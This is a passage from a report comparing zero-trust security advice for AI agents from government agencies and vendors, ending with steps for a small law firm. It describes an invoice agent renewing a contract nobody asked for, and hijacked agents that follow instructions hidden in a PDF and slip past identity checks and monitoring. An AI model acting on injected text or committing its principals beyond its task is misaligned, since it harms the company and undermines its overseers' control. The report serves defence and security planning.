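Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* applies three established principles to AI: verify explicitly, apply least privilege and assume breach. Microsoft warns that agents with too much access, or under an attacker's influence, can become "double agents".

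OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes between access and authority. In its example, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's payment limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract. An employee would recognise this as a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover renewals. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

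### An authorised agent under an attacker's control

Li and colleagues conclude that existing tools check "identity, but not intent". They focus on what they call the hijacked authorised agent. Authentication can stop an agent that has no valid credentials, and permissions can restrict one that tries to exceed them, but a hijacked agent has genuine credentials and may not need to exceed its permissions. Network monitoring is also of limited use, because the agent's traffic to its model provider is encrypted and the company has to allow it. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may miss the hijacking too, because the agent's actions can look like plausible work.

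*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* raises a similar objection to Anthropic's framework. A company that has authenticated an agent and approved its tools still has to decide whether each action the agent requests belongs to the current task.

Li and colleagues' own system, AEGIS, does not detect intent either. It checks an agent's behaviour against a profile that is effectively an access policy for a single task. They describe their approach as extending zero trust from identity to behaviour, so they object to zero trust as companies usually deploy it.

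### The seven tenets applied to agents

NIST's tenets show more precisely where zero trust fits agents and where it needs changing.

| Tenet | Change needed for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All data sources and computing services count as resources. | None | Tools and stored notes only make the list longer. |
| The company secures all communication. | None | Encryption protects a PDF in transit, whether or not it contains a hidden instruction. |
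| Access lasts for one session, with least privilege. | Decide by task and by call | An agent can make hundreds of calls in a session. |
| Policy is dynamic. | Add the task as a factor | NIST's examples describe the requester, the device and the surroundings. |
| The company monitors the integrity of its assets. | None | This still detects altered software, though a hijacked agent may run on unaltered software. |
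| Authentication and authorisation come before access. | Repeat for each important call | One legitimate call is weak evidence about the next. |
| The company collects information to improve security. | Record each call and its grant | Network traffic alone doesn't show who authorised an email. |

Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but their tenet on sessions lets a company rely on a check made "sometime recently". For a lawyer who opens 20 documents in half an hour, there is little difference between checking each request and relying on a recent check. At 10 calls a minute, the document agent would make 300 calls in that time based on one decision. In the agencies' hypothetical case, the customer-support agent kept using cached approvals after an attacker had compromised its scheduling component. The agencies therefore want a central policy decision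 for each request and fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

NIST also expects companies to use multi-factor authentication, such as a password combined with a code from a phone. An agent has no phone, so the nearest equivalent is a key held in protected hardware, with a person's approval for the riskiest requests.

Two of the tenets account for purpose indirectly. Least privilege depends on what the task needs, and NIST bases access policies on business needs. Both set limits before the agent acts, but neither tests whether an action within those limits serves the task. Zero trust checks whoever requests access, but the opposing party only supplies a PDF, and the firm's own agent requests the settlement memo.

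### Where the positions conflict

The agencies and vendors recommend nearly the same controls, including short-lived credentials, checks on individual actions and human approval for high-impact actions. A company has to build much the same thing whether these controls count as existing practice or a new form of it. The agencies and vendors do disagree on some practical points.

The first question is whose identity an agent should use. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and OpenAI warns companies not to treat an agent's identity as an employee's. At Anthropic, agents that do one job for the business have their own accounts, but Clinton describes an assistant on an employee's laptop as using that employee's credentials. The employee is accountable for the result. Clinton also requires logs to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Otherwise, the firm would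 have the same problem as when it gave the harness Alvarez's password.

The sources also disagree about measures that only slow an attacker down. In its guide, Anthropic judges a control by whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious, and counts rate limits among the measures that lose value against a patient automated attacker. The agencies recommend rate limits. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* is partly sceptical of Anthropic's test because attackers have to pay for the AI models they use.

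How much a rate limit helps depends on how soon the firm detects the theft. If the firm slowed the attacker from 10 documents a minute to one, the attacker would have only 60 of the folder's 500 documents after an hour, and detecting the theft by then would save the other 440. If nobody noticed, the attacker would have the whole folder in a little over eight hours.

The agencies and OpenAI also disagree over who should approve an action. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. OpenAI argues that a reviewing model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. OpenAI's rule is safer, because agents that share a model and read the same PDF may all be fooled by it.

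The dispute over purpose shrinks once permissions are narrow enough. An agent permitted to pay only one particular invoice could not renew the subscription, even though the supplier and the amount were acceptable. A profile like those in AEGIS would catch an agent that opened another client's files. But neither measure would stop an agent from sending a false summary to outside counsel.

*Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) proposes narrow grants, automatic tripwires that halt suspicious actions, and tamper-evident logs, but lists sophisticated injections and subtle leaks through summaries among the remaining risks. Keeping untrusted text away from components that can act would reduce such risks further, and a second log writer could show what the agent sent, though not whether it was true. Li and colleagues are therefore right that access checks leave a gap, but their own design doesn't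 close it either.

### Low-risk tasks and actual use

The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Under this advice, the law firm should not let the document agent read a folder containing a confidential settlement memo, however good its gateway is. The firm could use an agent to sort public court filings. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before automating it with an agent.

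In their own introduction, however, the agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The guidance also includes controls for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be needed if everyone followed the main advice. The agencies may intend the restriction to be temporary, since their conclusion recommends starting with low-risk tasks and putting containment ahead of efficiency until standards and evaluations mature. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July and last modified it in September. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that in October NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for and handling incidents with rogue agents.

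Anthropic already uses agents for more than low-risk work. By July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that the company's staff and systems submitted for review. The agent works in temporary virtual machines without access to production keys, and a person reviews its code before Anthropic accepts it. Other agents at Anthropic have their own accounts and work on projects for several days. These examples come from one well-equipped company and don't show how common such use is elsewhere.

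Clinton argues that "waiting for zero risk means waiting forever" and that companies should decide which risks they can limit and accept. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push people towards less well-governed tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, and Clinton's article explains how Anthropic's own product meets each requirement it sets. Microsoft's announcement also promotes the company's own assessment tools. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls Anthropic's guide "a commercial", partly because it names no authors and cites no references, but judges the security content competent.

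This commercial interest does not make the advice wrong. Clinton, too, recommends building experience on low-risk agents, and describes giving access to a small group first, watching the results and then expanding. OpenAI wants evidence that the limits work before a company grants an agent more autonomy. Their disagreement with the agencies is over whether companies can already judge when it is safe to expand. The vendors' case depends on a company having tested the controls itself, so a company that hasn't done so has good reason to follow the agencies.

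### Adoption, cost and effect

The research firm Gartner surveyed organisations about zero trust in the last quarter of 2023, before companies used agents on today's scale. Its *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024) reports that 63% of organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. According to Vumetric's *Essential steps for zero-trust strategy implementation* (2024), the sample was 303 security leaders whose organisations had already implemented zero trust or planned to. If the 63% is a share of that group, it overstates adoption among companies in general.

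Adoption is also usually partial. Gartner (2024) reported in April that a typical strategy covers half or less of an organisation's systems and reduces overall risk by a quarter or less. Only 16% of respondents expected to cover three-quarters or more of their systems, while 11% expected to cover less than a tenth. NIST had predicted in 2020 that most organisations would run a mixture of zero trust and older network defences. The US government also set partial goals. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* points out that civilian agencies had to meet initial objectives by 2024, while the Department of Defense required 91 specific activities by 2027. Anthropic's guide wrongly described these requirements as a single 2027 deadline for all federal agencies.

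Partial coverage is a particular problem for agents because they connect systems. If zero trust covers half of a company's systems, and an agent uses five of the company's systems chosen without regard to coverage, the chance that all five are covered is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A company can avoid this by connecting agents only to covered systems, but those may not be the ones its staff most want the agents to use.

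Zero trust took up less than a quarter of the security budget at 78% of organisations, according to Allwork.Space's *63 of organizations embrace zero trust security strategies* (2024). Of those surveyed, 62% expected their costs to rise, and 41% expected to need more staff. These figures cover zero trust as a whole, so they don't show what it costs to add controls for agents.

The evidence on effectiveness is weaker still. The reduction of a quarter or less in overall risk is Gartner's estimate, not a comparison of breaches at companies with and without zero trust. IT Brief New Zealand quotes Gartner's John Watts as saying that existing security metrics often miss what zero trust achieves, such as less movement of malware across a network. Vumetric reports that 56% of organisations were pursuing zero trust mainly because others cite it as best practice, which is not evidence that it works.

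Gartner's survey cannot show how many companies apply these controls to agents. Microsoft says its assessment tool draws on thousands of security implementations, but its announcement does not report how many of them limited what agents could do. In *Zero Trust for AI Agents: The Security Checklist* (2026), published by the training organisation SANS, Valenzuela believes that most organisations cannot even count the non-human identities in their systems. Dai and colleagues found that none of sixteen agent frameworks kept an independently checkable record. This evidence is firmer because it comes from examining code, but it covers only the tools available to companies, and a company could have added such a record itself.

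### What a small company should do first

A firm of ten people with no security staff cannot work through the 700 controls in Microsoft's zero-trust workshop. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* explains that Anthropic's lowest tier of controls is sufficient on its own only for small teams. According to ForkLog, that tier includes a unique cryptographic identity for each agent, short-lived tokens and a rule that denies anything not explicitly allowed. A small firm could start with these steps:

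1. List every agent in use, including any that employees connected themselves, with the person responsible for it, the data it can read and the actions it can take.
2. Choose a first task in which a mistake would be cheap and the data is not confidential.
3. Write down which content an outsider could have written or altered. If an agent reads such content, don't let it send, pay or delete anything without a person's approval.
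4. Give each agent its own account with only the access it needs, and never an employee's password.
5. Keep backups and logs where the agent cannot change them, and practise both stopping the agent and revoking its access.

OpenAI's checklist also begins with an inventory, which takes time but little money. The third step probably offers the most protection for the effort. If the agent can only save email drafts, an injected instruction to write to a journalist produces a draft that a lawyer can delete. Checking 20 drafts a day, at a minute each, would take 20 minutes.

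Clinton recommends removing dangerous actions from the agent's list of tools, which administrators of some commercial products can do in the settings. A hijacked model then cannot call them, but a thief who has copied the agent's token could still perform them, so the account itself should also lack permission to send or delete.

Most small firms will rent an agent from a provider. OpenAI explains that the provider then largely takes over securing the infrastructure and keeping customers separate. The firm still decides who may use the agent, which data it can reach and which actions need approval.

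A small firm should also ask what records it will receive. In July 2026, Clinton wrote that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not yet cover its assistant Claude Cowork. Customers could instead send Cowork's activity to their own monitoring system, and this data included the text of prompts by default. The firm would need somewhere to store the data and, if the prompts mentioned clients, would have to protect it as carefully as the matter folders.
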